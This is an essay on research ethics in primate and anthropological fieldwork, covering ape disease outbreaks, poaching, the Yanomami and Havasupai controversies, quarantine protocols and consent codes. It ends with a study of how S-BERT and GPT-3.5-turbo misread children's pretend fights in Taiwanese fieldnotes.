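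Five years later, an outbreak killed five of about 56 chimpanzees in another Kibale community, Kanyawara. Researchers reached only one body in time to examine it, that of a two-year-old named Betty. In *Lethal Respiratory Disease Associated with Human Rhinovirus C in Wild Chimpanzees*, Scully, Basnet and colleagues (2018) reported finding rhinovirus C, a cause of the common cold, throughout her airways and no other pathogen. They found no rhinovirus in droppings from 41 other chimpanzees, but the virus seldom survives the gut. The diagnosis for the whole outbreak therefore depends on Betty, who died at least two months before the four adults did. All the chimpanzees the team checked, including 24 from elsewhere in Africa, had a gene variant that makes human children more vulnerable to this virus.

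The epidemic at Ngogo, which struck while that community was splitting, killed 25 of 205 chimpanzees. Kanyawara, 10 kilometres away, had an outbreak in the same weeks. Negrey, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous outbreaks of respiratory disease in wild chimpanzees caused by distinct viruses*, showed that a different virus caused each outbreak, though people had feared that a single disease was spreading through the forest. They found metapneumovirus in droppings from seven of 11 sick chimpanzees at Ngogo, and human respirovirus 3 in five of 14 at Kanyawara. None of these animals had tested positive shortly before. A larger share of the Kanyawara chimpanzees fell ill, but the virus killed none of them directly. One female who was still weak from it died after other chimpanzees attacked her.

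Negrey and colleagues also estimated how easily the viruses spread. The basic reproductive number, *R*₀, is the average number of others that one sick animal infects at the start of an outbreak. It is the rate of transmission multiplied by the time for which an animal is infectious. For Ngogo this gives

*R*₀ = 1.13 per day × 1.12 days ≈ 1.27

An outbreak can grow whenever *R*₀ is above 1, so one infected visitor could start an epidemic. The consequences vary widely. *Outbreaks of human respiratory syncytial virus in wild gorillas* (Jochum, Singa-Niatou and colleagues, 2026) describes three outbreaks in the Congo Basin in 2019 in which 22 of 29 gorillas fell ill and all recovered.

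### Who brought the viruses?

The genetic evidence that these viruses originally came from people is strong, but it doesn't show who carried them into the forest. The metapneumovirus from Ngogo was 98.69% identical to its closest human match, from Brazil, and 98.67% identical to one from a mountain gorilla in Rwanda. Negrey and colleagues therefore acknowledged that another animal might have passed it from people to the chimpanzees.

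Weary, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Common cold viruses circulating in children threaten wild chimpanzees*, studied how human colds might reach chimpanzees. Between 2019 and 2021 they took nasal swabs about once a month from 234 children living near Kibale and 30 adults who worked in the forest. They found a respiratory pathogen in 26% of the children's swabs and 9% of the adults'. Two thirds of the adults' positive swabs came from people with no symptoms. The team concluded that adults probably catch colds from children without noticing and then infect chimpanzees.

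This explanation fits rhinovirus well, since rhinovirus accounted for most of the adults' symptomless infections. The explanation fits the outbreaks of 2016 and 2017 less well, because none of the 30 adults tested positive for either virus responsible. The team also detected no human respiratory virus in the chimpanzees during the study, so it couldn't trace a transmission.

Other records from Kanyawara don't show a simple link between more people and more disease. Emery Thompson, Machanda and colleagues (2018), in *Risk factors for respiratory illness in a community of wild chimpanzees*, found that respiratory illness contributed to 27% of deaths over 31 years, more than any other known cause. But the chimpanzees' illness didn't rise and fall with illness in the nearby village, and they didn't cough more when more researchers visited. The team also listed 14 epidemics at five African sites.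 Each epidemic killed more than one chimpanzee, and together they killed 72, but researchers had identified a human virus in only five of the epidemics.

Köster, Lapuente and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Human-Borne Pathogens* that there is generally no unquestionable proof that people have infected wild apes, partly because researchers seldom test both at the same time. In two outbreaks when they did test both, people who spent time with the apes had the same virus. Researchers and tourists are the most likely source at Taï. At Kibale, the virus could also have come from a ranger or from a villager whose crops the chimpanzees raided.

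Some epidemics are not caused by people. An Ebola virus killed about a quarter of a 43-member community at Taï in 1994, and a researcher caught it from a carcass. Gogarten, Düx and colleagues (2024) reported in *An ounce of prevention is better* that a kind of anthrax found in the rainforest causes nearly 40% of mammal deaths in the park. Without researchers there to examine the bodies, nobody would have known which deaths people had caused.

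### Poachers and protectors

Habituated apes learn not to fear people, which puts them in danger where there are poachers. In Kahuzi-Biega National Park, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, guides had been habituating gorillas since 1970. War broke out in 1996, and the military disarmed the rangers. *Vulnerability of Habituated Grauer's Gorilla to Poaching in the Kahuzi-Biega National Park* (Kasereka, Muhigwa and colleagues, 2006) reports interviews with 42 former poachers who had taken jobs with the park. Nearly all said that a habituated gorilla was easier to kill because it was less likely to flee, hide or charge.

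The team also compared a census from 1996 with one from 2000 and the survivors that staff could recognise:

| | Habituated gorillas | Other gorillas |
|---|---|---|
| Alive in 1996 | 59 | 199 |
| Counted as survivors | 17 | 113 |
| Lost | 71% | 43% |
| Lost if 13 habituated survivors went unrecognised | 49% | 50% |

The last row is a check on the team's result. The team would have counted a habituated gorilla that had joined an unfamiliar family as dead in one column and as a survivor in the other. Thirteen such mistakes would erase the difference. That many seems unlikely, since staff were monitoring 88 of the roughly 130 gorillas left, and the poachers' accounts also support the result. But the habituated families lived in the tourist area, and poachers may have killed more of them partly for that reason.

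Researchers can also keep poachers away. N'Goran, Boesch and colleagues (2012), in *Hunting, Law Enforcement, and African Primate Conservation*, found up to 100 times as many monkeys per square kilometre near Taï's research station and tourist site as in the southeast of the park. The southeast has more roads and people, which explains some of the gap, but monkeys were still more common near the station or tourist site after the team allowed for this. The Max Planck Society, in its account of Köndgen's study, reported that this protection had saved more chimpanzees than human diseases had killed.

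The evidence from Cameroon is more mixed. *Thirty years of arboreal wildlife trends in an African rainforest* (Dehaudt, Bose and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of monkeys, hornbills and parrots around a research station that closed in 1999 and reopened in 2016. Ten of the 12 species became more common in the station's early years, but many were scarcer by 2017. No species recovered after the researchers returned, which suggests that their presence was not the only factor. Hunters had meanwhile switched from snares to guns and begun selling more of what they killed. The study also had no comparison site without a station.

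*Tropical field stations yield high conservation return on investment* (2024) surveyed 157 field stations. Leaders of over 80% of them reported less hunting, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. The best case for habituation may be the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes. Köster and colleagues cite figures showing that habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year between 1967 and 2008, while those with only ordinary protection declined by 0.7% a year. The habituated gorillas also had vets and close guarding. Habituation therefore seems safest where somebody will keep paying for the guards, because gorillas can stay tame after their protection ends, as those of Kahuzi-Biega did.

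### The Yanomami and their anthropologist

The Yanomami live in the rainforest on both sides of the border between Venezuela and Brazil. The American anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon began fieldwork among them in 1964, and his *Yanomamö: The Fierce People* (1968) became a standard university text. In it, he described collecting their genealogies. Yanomami avoid saying the names of dead relatives and important men, so villagers amused themselves by giving him invented and often obscene names, which he wrote down for months before he found out. He then questioned children and people's enemies, and used what he had learned about the norm to check their answers, taking people's anger at hearing a name as a sign that it was genuine.

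The main scientific dispute concerns an article Chagnon published in *Science* in 1988, "Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population". He compared 137 men known as *unokai*, who had undergone a purification ritual after a killing, with 243 men who had not. On average, the unokai had about two and a half times as many wives and three times as many children. He suggested that a reputation for killing might increase men's reproductive success.

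Part of the gap came from age. More than half the unokai were over 40, compared with about a fifth of the other men, and older men have had longer to become fathers. But the difference was still substantial among men over 40. In Chagnon's own breakdown, the unokai in that age group averaged 7.0 children, about 1.7 times the other men's average of 4.2.

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that headmen tend to have several wives and had usually killed, so leadership might explain why killers had more children. Chagnon replied that the difference mostly remained when he left headmen out. Ferguson also pointed out that Chagnon had counted only living men. If killers often died young in revenge attacks, leaving out the dead would overstate how many children killers had on average. The French anthropologist Bruce Albert questioned the category of killer, because a man could perform the ritual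 after shooting an arrow into a corpse or after killing by sorcery. Stephen Beckerman and his colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems in a 2009 study of the Waorani of Ecuador by reconstructing the lives of dead warriors as well as living ones. They found that the most aggressive men had no more wives or children than milder men. The Waorani may differ from the Yanomami, but Chagnon's data couldn't establish that killing caused the extra children.

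By then the argument had become political. In the late 1980s tens of thousands of gold miners invaded Yanomami land in Brazil, bringing malaria and violence, while officials planned to divide it into 19 separate pieces. Manuela Carneiro da Cunha, writing for the Brazilian Anthropological Association, complained that newspapers were using Chagnon's findings to portray the Yanomami as killers while their land was at stake. The Yanomami leader Davi Kopenawa later said that Chagnon was no friend of his people and had only hostile words for them.

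Chagnon thought it dishonest to hide violence for political reasons, and argued that a people's rights should not depend on their being peaceful. He dropped "The Fierce People" from the title of later editions of his book. His critics have not shown that the government would have acted differently without his work. The miners wanted gold whatever the Yanomami were like, and Brazil recognised a single continuous territory in 1992. Still, Chagnon chose a title that summed up a whole people as violent, and such a label is useful to anyone who wants to split them up.

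### Measles, accusations and blood

In 1968 Chagnon joined an expedition led by the geneticist James Neel, which vaccinated Yanomami in Venezuela during a measles epidemic. In *Darkness in El Dorado* (2000), the writer Patrick Tierney alleged that the vaccine had started the epidemic or made it worse, and connected the expedition to secret American radiation experiments on people. He also accused Chagnon of inventing data and provoking the wars he described. Before the book appeared, the anthropologists Terence Turner and Leslie Sponsel warned leaders of the American Anthropological Association (AAA) of a coming scandal and treated the worst charges as credible.

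The measles charge was false. The disease had reached the area before the expedition vaccinated anyone, and the weakened virus in the vaccine is not known to spread from person to person. The University of Michigan, where Neel had worked, and the American Society of Human Genetics both rejected the charge. A medical team at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, which had no such connection to Neel, also rejected it.

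The AAA set up its own El Dorado Task Force, and its board accepted the task force's report in May 2002. The task force cleared Neel of causing the epidemic, but criticised how the expedition had obtained consent and how Chagnon had portrayed the Yanomami. Thomas Gregor and Daniel Gross then reviewed the inquiry and argued that it had been unfair. In 2005 the AAA's members voted 846 to 338 to withdraw the association's acceptance of the report. In their resolution, they said that the AAA had published serious accusations without evaluating them and had damaged the reputations of the accused.

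The historian Alice Dreger spent a year on the case and concluded in 2011 that Tierney's claims about Neel and Chagnon were false. Tierney had relied on a dossier against Chagnon that he attributed to the anthropologist Leda Martins. Martins told Dreger she had only translated it into Portuguese, and Dreger found evidence that Tierney had written it himself. Dreger also published an email in which Jane Hill, who chaired the task force, called the book "just a piece of sleaze". Hill still thought the AAA had to respond, because the accusations could endanger anthropologists' work in Latin America.

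The vote and Dreger's research answered the gravest accusations, but some complaints about the fieldwork did not rest on Tierney's claims. Neel's team had taken thousands of blood samples in exchange for trade goods, and American laboratories kept the samples in freezers for decades. Many Yanomami had understood that the blood would help doctors treat disease, and had not expected anyone to keep it. The Yanomami destroy the remains and belongings of their dead, so it distressed them that strangers still had their relatives' blood. In 2015 American institutions returned 2,693 vials, and Yanomami in Brazil buried the blood in the forest.

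### Blood from the Grand Canyon

Some of these harms involved mistakes. Turnbull misunderstood the Ik, and Tierney's false accusations harmed the researchers he accused. More accurate research would have helped in both cases. In other cases, the harm came from what researchers did with information that was true or at least well founded.

The Havasupai live in and around the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In the early 1990s, many gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University because they were worried by their high rate of diabetes. The consent form referred broadly to "behavioral/medical disorders", but members of the tribe understood the project to be about diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai woman, attended a student's presentation at the university,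 heard about research on her people's blood, and asked whether the student had permission.

The geneticist in charge, Therese Markow, maintained that donors had consented to wider research. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the broad consent form was adequate.

The Havasupai objected to the migration research even though the genetic evidence for migration from Asia is good. They hold that their people originated in the canyon, and tribal leaders regarded this history as a foundation of their claim to the land. Research on inbreeding and schizophrenia could also stigmatise members who had never given blood. A donor could not have consented to that risk on everyone's behalf, even with a clear consent form.

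### A village in print

The American anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes spent a year in a small village in County Kerry, Ireland, in the mid-1970s. Her book *Saints, Scholars, and Schizophrenics* (1979) argued that rural decline and family life were contributing to mental illness, especially among bachelor sons. She wrote that parents belittled one son until he felt fit only to stay at home and run the farm, while they encouraged their other children to leave. She called the village "Ballybran" and disguised its people, but an Irish journalist soon worked out where it was, and the villagers could recognise themselves and their neighbours.

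Later studies cast doubt on part of her argument. They suggested that schizophrenia was probably no more common in Ireland than elsewhere, despite the country's very high rates of hospital admission for it. But the villagers complained largely about what she had got right. One told her that whispering something by the fire was very different from seeing it in print, where it became "a public shame". The schoolmaster said he wasn't questioning her science, but asked whether people didn't have a right to live without being analysed.

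When Scheper-Hughes returned to the village in 1999, the villagers made her leave. In "Ire in Ireland" (2000), she admitted that she had not written enough about what she admired there, and suggested that pseudonyms make authors less polite about people than they would be in person. More balance and politeness might have softened the book, but an honest account of how parents chose which son to keep at home would still have hurt the sons who read it, and their neighbours would still have recognised them behind the pseudonyms.

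### Ethnography for an army

Armies have long sought anthropologists' knowledge. During the Vietnam War, the US government translated Georges Condominas's ethnography of a highland village for soldiers without his permission. From 2007, the US Army's Human Terrain System attached small teams of researchers to combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan. The teams interviewed local people and advised commanders on matters such as feuds, tribal politics and villagers' needs.

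The AAA's executive board condemned the programme that year. It argued that people could hardly refuse an interview when the interviewer arrived with armed soldiers, that commanders might use the answers to choose targets, and that the programme would make other anthropologists look like spies. An AAA commission added in 2009 that work done for a military mission, in a war zone and with a risk of coercion, was not a legitimate use of anthropology. Three of the programme's researchers also died from attacks in 2008 and 2009.

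Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist who helped design the programme, thought that soldiers who didn't understand a society were likely to kill more of its people. She argued that if anthropologists stayed away, commanders would still make the same decisions, but with worse information. In one Afghan district, a team noticed many widows whose sons might join the insurgents for the pay, and the brigade responded with job training for the women. The brigade's commander said combat operations had fallen by 60% since the team arrived, but the Army published no comparison that could show the team was responsible.

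McFate's argument is strongest where an error would lead to violence, for example if soldiers mistook a wedding party firing into the air for an attack. But the brigade also had enemies it meant to capture or kill, and a good ethnographer could help it find them. The public record doesn't show that a team's interviews led to a particular killing, though outsiders would have little chance of finding out. A villager who explained which families were feuding over water could not know whether the soldiers would help settle the feud or recruit one side as informers, and a more accurate explanation would make either plan work better.

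## Which safeguards did fieldworkers adopt, and do they work?

The rules for watching wild apes deal mainly with infection and are detailed enough to specify when an observer should change her mask. The codes for studying people cover consent, honesty and control over the results, and they leave far more to the researcher's judgement.

### Quarantine before the forest

The Taï Chimpanzee Project in Côte d'Ivoire, which lost chimpanzees to several human viruses, added safeguards over nearly two decades. According to *Human quarantine* (Grützmacher, Keil and colleagues, 2017), the project began in 1992 by keeping sick people out of the forest and taking its rubbish away. It set a minimum distance of 5 metres from the chimpanzees in 1999 and later raised this to 7. Staff started disinfecting their boots and changing their clothes in 2002, and wearing masks in 2004. After an outbreak in 2009,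 everyone who wanted to see the chimpanzees had to spend five days in a separate camp first.

Gilardi, Gillespie and colleagues included the Taï protocol in *Best Practice Guidelines for Health Monitoring and Disease Control*, published by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), as an example for other ape sites. The quarantine starts on a Friday afternoon, when field assistants return from a week off. Anyone with symptoms stays in the village. The others live apart until Wednesday, with their own kitchen, and give throat swabs on Saturday and Wednesday. Staff test the swabs for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and metapneumovirus, the two viruses that caused the worst outbreaks at Taï.

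In the forest, observers wear masks and keep 7 metres away. They are too close if the chimpanzee they are following watches them, and they quietly walk off if other chimpanzees approach. There should never be more observers than adult chimpanzees. Nobody may leave food, spit or defecate in the forest, and anyone who can't wait has to carry their faeces back to camp in a plastic bag. People who take their field boots or clothes out of the forest pay a fine. When one observer falls ill, everyone who has been following the same chimpanzees stops for three days.

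The protocol needs this many rules because none of them is reliable alone. A sneeze can carry droplets more than 10 metres, so observers need masks even at the proper distance. Half of the people who fall ill with RSV have symptoms within 4.4 days, and 95% within 6.3, so somebody infected on the way to the park could finish the five-day quarantine feeling well. Grützmacher and colleagues recommended adding a sixth day, and Gilardi and colleagues advised at least seven in total. But quarantine is expensive, and people can do little work during it. The project was still using five days when Rolland, Nodé-Langlois and colleagues (2025) described its rules in *Evidence of organized but not disorganized attachment in wild Western chimpanzee offspring*.

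### Are the apes healthier?

Grützmacher and colleagues followed 223 people through the Taï quarantine in a year. Eighteen fell ill, 17 of them during quarantine, before they could go near a chimpanzee. The team tested 13 of those 17 and found no virus in any of them, which makes the quarantine's success less clear. The eighteenth person, who fell ill after leaving quarantine, was the only one with RSV. Because the project also watched for symptoms, it kept this person away from the chimpanzees and sent everyone who had been in contact with them back into quarantine.

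Taï had six major outbreaks between 1999 and 2006. After it introduced quarantine, it had one more, in 2009, which began when people ignored the rules. Grützmacher and colleagues thought this pattern encouraging but acknowledged that seven outbreaks were too few for a statistical test. The rules haven't kept out every virus. In 2016, chimpanzees there had an outbreak of human coronavirus OC43, which usually gives people colds (Patrono, Samuni and colleagues, 2018). Taï's routine swabs would not have detected it, because staff test them only for RSV and metapneumovirus.

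More direct evidence comes from Ngogo, where the project tightened its rules after the 2017 epidemic. Before then, researchers had to stay about 15 feet (4.5 metres) from the chimpanzees, and the project discouraged people with symptoms from working but didn't forbid it. Afterwards it banned anyone with symptoms from the forest, required masks and hand sanitiser, and increased the distance to at least 20 feet. *Masking, distancing and quarantines keep chimps safe from human disease, study shows* (Mittan, 2025) reports the results of a study led by the primatologist Jacob Negrey. The chimpanzees coughed 1.73% of the time before the new rules and 0.356% afterwards. After the project added a week's quarantine for people arriving from abroad, the figure fell to 0.075%. The chimpanzees' droppings and urine also contained less human virus.

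Negrey called this the first evidence that such protocols work, but the comparison did not include a second community that kept the old rules. Coughing would have fallen after the epidemic anyway, as survivors recovered and gained some immunity. The Ngogo community was also splitting in two during these years, so any virus had fewer chimpanzees to infect at once. These explanations fit the first drop better than the second, which came years after the epidemic.

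Gorillas in the Congo Basin caught RSV in 2019 at sites where masks and a distance of 7 to 10 metres were standard. Jochum and colleagues found one type of RSV in the first group and a different one in the other two, so people must have brought the virus in at least twice within a few months. The sites then enforced masks more strictly, kept people at least 10 metres away and introduced quarantine for staff. Jochum and colleagues knew of no outbreak of the COVID-19 virus among habituated wild apes and credited measures like these. Apes can catch that virus. IGCP's *Policy Brief on Africa's Great Apes and COVID-19* (2022) mentions zoo gorillas that caught it from keepers who had no symptoms. But wild apes also had far fewer tourists near them for much of the pandemic, which may also help explain the lack of outbreaks.

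Tourists are much harder to control than researchers. Weber, Kalema-Zikusoka and Stevens (2020), in *Lack of Rule-Adherence During Mountain Gorilla Tourism Encounters*, reported on 53 visits to gorillas in Bwindi, Uganda, in 2014. Park staff explained the 7-metre rule before 51 of the visits, and people broke it on 52. An observer recorded the smallest distance between a person and a gorilla every two minutes. It was 7 metres or less in 68% of 1,604 checks, and 3 metres or less in 14%. Some gorillas may have approached the people, but the rule applies then too. Visitors pay a great deal to see a gorilla, which gives guides an obvious reason to let them stay close. Masks may be easier to enforce, since nearly three quarters of the tourists surveyed said they would have worn one. According to IGCP, people were still routinely breaking the distance rules in 2022.

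### Animals can't sign a form

No ape or monkey has agreed to be studied, but fieldworkers can treat an animal's fear or threats as a refusal. The team habituating moor macaques in Sulawesi did this by retreating from any animal that showed distress. In 7% of encounters, the macaques approached within 10 metres. The researchers then stood still, and moved away if the animals tried to come within 5 metres.

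These rules respect what a macaque wants at the time, but they are a weak substitute for consent. A macaque can't consider whether losing its fear of people will make it easier to shoot in five years. Habituation also gradually removes the reactions that researchers would count as a refusal.

The best reply is that researchers must consider the risks on the animals' behalf before they begin. Hernández Tienda and colleagues first tried drones, but vegetation blocked the view, and camera traps, but these recorded too little detail. They started habituating the macaques only once they had enough money and staff to watch for poachers over the long term. They left in March 2020 because of COVID-19, but local researchers kept checking on the groups occasionally.

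The law may not require anyone to review such a decision. *Inquiring Pant‐Hoots in Wild Chimpanzees*, a study in Loango, Gabon, reports that German law classed the work as non-animal research that needed no ethical approval, because the team only watched. Observers can still give chimpanzees colds. The team did need permits from Gabon, and its members quarantined, wore masks and kept a distance of 8 metres.

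### The anthropologists' own principles

A task force of anthropologists drafted the American Anthropological Association's (AAA) 2012 Principles of Professional Responsibility after the arguments over the Yanomami and the US Army's Human Terrain System. The first of the seven principles is to do no harm. Under it, anthropologists should think through possible harms, including harm to people's dignity, before starting work with people or other primates, and should be willing to abandon a project. The other six are to be open about methods and sponsors, obtain consent, weigh competing obligations, share results, protect records and treat colleagues properly.

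Under the AAA's principle on consent, researchers should explain the study's goals, funding and likely effects, and keep discussing consent as the work develops. This suits long fieldwork better than a single signature would. The AAA cares more about the quality of the consent than about whether anyone signed a form. The Human Terrain interviews would hardly have met this standard.

An anthropologist who breaks the principles will probably face no penalty from the AAA. It stopped judging complaints against individual members in the 1990s, and critics argued that its later inquiry into Chagnon broke this policy. A university, funder or journal may still act if its own rules cover the case.

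In the United States, most university researchers who study people must also satisfy an institutional review board, a committee that examines their plans in advance. The historian Zachary Schrag argued in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials designed this system around medical research and extended it to the social sciences without understanding them. A doctor testing a drug can describe every procedure before the study starts, but an ethnographer often can't, as Nelson's change of topic in Brazil shows. Signed consent forms can also endanger the people being studied. If an ethnographer is living among people who entered a country illegally, the forms might be the only record of who they are.

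Boards can adapt to some of this. Since 2019, federal rules have let them waive signatures in communities where people don't normally sign forms, if the risk is minimal and the researcher records consent another way. They can also approve a general plan and ask to see major changes. An outside reviewer may notice a risk that a researcher eager for data has overlooked. But a board that looked mainly for consent forms and pseudonyms might well have approved the study of the Irish village, where the pseudonyms failed.

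### Rules written by the people studied

The San are Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, many of whose ancestors were hunter-gatherers. Researchers have studied them intensively for over a century. In 2017, representatives of three South African San communities, the !Xun, Khwe and ǂKhomani, published the San Code of Research Ethics, which they wrote with the South African San Institute and with help from lawyers and a European research project.

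Under the San Code, researchers must show respect, honesty, fairness and care, and follow a process that the San Council manages. The San want a say from the first idea through to publication. Researchers should describe their plans in clear language, without assuming that San people can't understand complicated plans. They should also offer something in return, such as training, paid work as translators or a share of any profits. Under the code, researchers show a lack of care if they leave nothing behind that improves people's lives.

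The San can refuse to work again with an institution whose researchers break the code, and in extreme cases they may publish the researchers' names in a "black book". This is a real threat to an anthropologist who hopes to return or whose university has other projects in the area, but much less of one to a geneticist who already has the samples and doesn't need to return. The code isn't law, and San communities in Namibia and Botswana didn't write it.

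The CARE principles address samples and records that have already left the community. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and data experts, published them in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Scientists had already agreed on the FAIR principles, which aim to make data findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. But a data set can meet all four conditions while the people it describes have no say in who uses it.

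Under CARE, Indigenous peoples should be able to govern data about themselves, and anyone who keeps the data should record where it came from, what people agreed to and what limits apply to later use. If the Havasupai blood samples had carried such a record, later researchers would have had to ask before using them for anything new. The alliance can't punish anyone who ignores CARE, so enforcement depends on archives, funders and governments making compliance a condition of access or funding. CARE is also hard to enforce once someone has copied the data.

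### When leaders and members disagree

The San Code and CARE give the group a say as well as the individual. In 2010 geneticists published the genomes of several San men from Namibia. Each man had agreed, but San leaders objected that the team had bypassed them. Like the Havasupai, the leaders had reason to worry about findings that reflect on people who never took part.

But leaders may agree to research that some members would refuse, or block research that some members want, perhaps because it would expose the leaders' own conduct. The bioethicist Eric Juengst also pointed out in "Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research" (1998) that the group that can give permission is seldom the group that the results describe. For example, a genetic study of people in one valley would reveal a good deal about their relatives in the next, but the first valley's council can't consent on those relatives'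 behalf.

Defenders of group consent usually reply that it should add to individual consent, never replace it. A woman can then refuse an interview even if her council has welcomed the ethnographer. Refusing may be awkward if her neighbours know about it, so the ethnographer should give her a way to decline in private. Requiring both kinds of consent answers the first worry fairly well, but it doesn't help a member who wants to speak when the council has said no.

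It seems sensible to decide based on who would bear the risk. A study of a people's origins puts all of them at risk, so one donor's consent isn't enough. The council has a much weaker claim to stop a woman from describing how her husband treats her, even though her story may embarrass the community. Many projects fall between these cases. Juengst's difficulty also remains, although consulting one affected community is better than consulting none.

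### Cameras instead of observers

Researchers can also reduce harm by accepting that they will learn less, for example by using camera traps, which start recording when something moves in front of them. People still have to visit the cameras to change the batteries, but they don't have to follow the apes or get them used to people, so the risks of infection and poaching are lower.

Researchers can use cameras to study even rare behaviour without habituating the animals. Bersacola, McLennan and colleagues (2025), in *Camera Traps Document Infant Corpse Carrying Behaviour in Multiple Unhabituated Chimpanzee Populations*, looked for chimpanzees carrying dead infants, usually a mother with her own. Cameras around 18 communities recorded ten cases in seven of them. The average rate was 0.46 cases a year, compared with 0.20 in published observations of ten habituated communities. This doesn't prove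 that cameras are more than twice as good at detecting the behaviour, because infants may have died more often in the communities with cameras.

Apes notice cameras. In "Novelty Response of Wild African Apes to Camera Traps", Ammie Kalan and her colleagues (2019) examined how 43 groups of chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas at 14 African sites reacted to camera traps. Bonobos and gorillas were more inclined to look at the cameras than chimpanzees were, and bonobos were the most likely to be alarmed, though strong reactions were rare in all three species. Apes living near a long-term research site looked for less time, perhaps because they were used to people's equipment. A camera has a smaller observer effect than a person, but the effect isn't zero and differs between species.

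The greater loss is context, because a fixed camera may record a chimpanzee hitting another but miss the theft that provoked it and the bystanders outside the picture. Altmann recommended following one animal all day, which a fixed camera can't do, and Bersacola and colleagues didn't know how many chimpanzees lived in most of the communities they studied. Such footage would seldom be enough to identify a norm. Cameras also film passing villagers, a problem that Chris Sandbrook and his colleagues (2018) called "human bycatch", and those villagers haven't consented either.

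Replacing observers with cameras could also expose the animals to poachers, because the presence of researchers deters poaching, as the Max Planck Society reports it did at Taï. This is a strong objection to leaving a site where the apes have lost their fear of people. It is weaker where nobody has habituated them yet, because rangers can patrol a forest without getting close to its apes. A project that leaves should first make sure someone will pay for the patrols.

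### Brazil's policy of no contact

Some peoples in the Amazon avoid all lasting contact with outsiders. Until the 1980s, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, tried to attract such groups by leaving out metal pots and machetes, and many of their members died of infections soon after meeting its teams. Funai changed its policy in 1987, under pressure from field agents such as Sydney Possuelo who had led such teams. It now tries to locate isolated groups, mainly from aircraft, satellite images and abandoned camps, and to keep everyone else off their land. Its staff make contact only if a group seeks it or faces serious danger.

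By staying away, Funai gives up almost everything an ethnographer would want to know. It can count roofs and gardens, but it can't ask people what they value, whether they are ill or whether they would like a vaccine. For about 26 years, it watched over one man in Rondônia, the last survivor of his group. Its staff left him tools and seeds, and he made clear he wanted no visitors, once by shooting an agent with an arrow. When he died in 2022, nobody knew his name or what language he spoke.

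The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* in 2015 that leaving isolated groups alone was not a safe choice. Small isolated populations may die out, and loggers, miners or missionaries are likely to reach them eventually without bringing a doctor. Walker and Hill thought governments should instead plan contact carefully and keep providing medical care long afterwards. Hill had also interviewed people who had come out of isolation, and concluded that they had stayed away more from fear of attack than from a wish to be alone.

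Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, and several Funai veterans replied that earlier planned contacts had also killed many people, and that governments seldom keep paying for the doctors. They regarded hiding and shooting arrows as a clear refusal of contact. Hill may be right that many groups would choose differently if they knew they would be safe, but an observer can't confirm this from a distance, and asking them would expose them to disease. Because a government can still make contact later but can't undo an epidemic, it has good reason to wait unless the danger is already close.

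In 2014 a group near the Peruvian border chose to approach a village in Brazil, and some of them caught influenza. They recovered after a medical team treated and vaccinated them. Through interpreters, they described violent attacks by outsiders. Funai can therefore respond quickly when a group makes contact, but only if it has staff and doctors nearby. It needs guards even more, because miners can ignore the rule that keeps ethnographers away.

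## How well do AI systems read the norms of a group?

Funai protects isolated peoples by keeping its distance, so it learns very little about what they value. A language model has no physical contact with a group either, but it can read what members and visitors have written about the group. Reading can't spread influenza, but it isn't obvious how much a model can learn about a group's norms this way.

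### Pretend fights in a Taiwanese village

Between 1958 and 1960, the American anthropologists Arthur and Margery Wolf studied children in Xia Xizhou, a village of about 600 people near Taipei. A local teenager, identified in the notes as MC, recorded what the children said and did, in episodes of about 250 words. The Wolfs never published a systematic analysis, and the notes stayed in Arthur Wolf's private library until the anthropologist Jing Xu got permission to use them in 2018. *Reading children's moral dramas in anthropological fieldnotes* (Xu and Hernandez, 2025) compared Xu's reading of 1,678 observations with readings by two AI models.

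The first model, S-BERT, measures how similar texts are. It turns each passage into a vector, in this case a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Xu and Hernandez chose six themes (family, school, play, cooperation, conflict and shopping), listed keywords for each, and turned those lists into vectors as well. They then scored each observation *A* against each theme *B* by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

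similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| |*B*|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Conflict came first in 827 observations, play in 759, and the other four themes combined in 92.

The children did fight a lot, but when Xu read the observations that ranked highest on conflict, she found that a small share described games. In one, boys duelled with sticks, and everyone laughed when a five-year-old shouted "Yi! I kill you." Another duel, fought with bare hands, scored higher on conflict than a real fight in which a six-year-old hit a younger boy and was then hit with a stick by his grandmother.

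Xu gave the second model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 24 episodes of pretend fighting and asked it to judge the mood of each, describe the topic, and score it from 0 to 10 for conflict, cooperation and pretend play. It generally recognised the pretending but scored the episodes high for conflict and fairly low for cooperation, even though children can't keep up a pretend fight without cooperating. Its output described one game, in which children carried and killed a make-believe pig, as "cruel and violent". The children were imitating a festival in northern Taiwan at which people slaughter pigs and display them as temple offerings.

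In another game, three boys threatened a seven-year-old girl, whom they called the Strange Bird, with anti-aircraft guns and Nike missiles. The model identified the girl as the bird but did not recognise the bird as a military aircraft. The year before, the US Army had sent a Nike missile unit to a site 13 kilometres from the village.

Some of the model's answers are more defensible than Xu allows. In the bare-handed duel, one boy complained twice that his opponent wasn't playing fair, fell over, and stopped for a while. The model scored the episode 7 for both conflict and pretend play. Xu was also the only judge, and she had picked the 24 cases because S-BERT had misread them. Nobody gave the same notes to human readers who knew equally little about Taiwan. When Xu ran the test in 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, did better on these notes than the newer GPT-4o-mini. Much stronger models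 have since replaced both. The study shows what kind of mistake to look for, but not how often a current model would make it.

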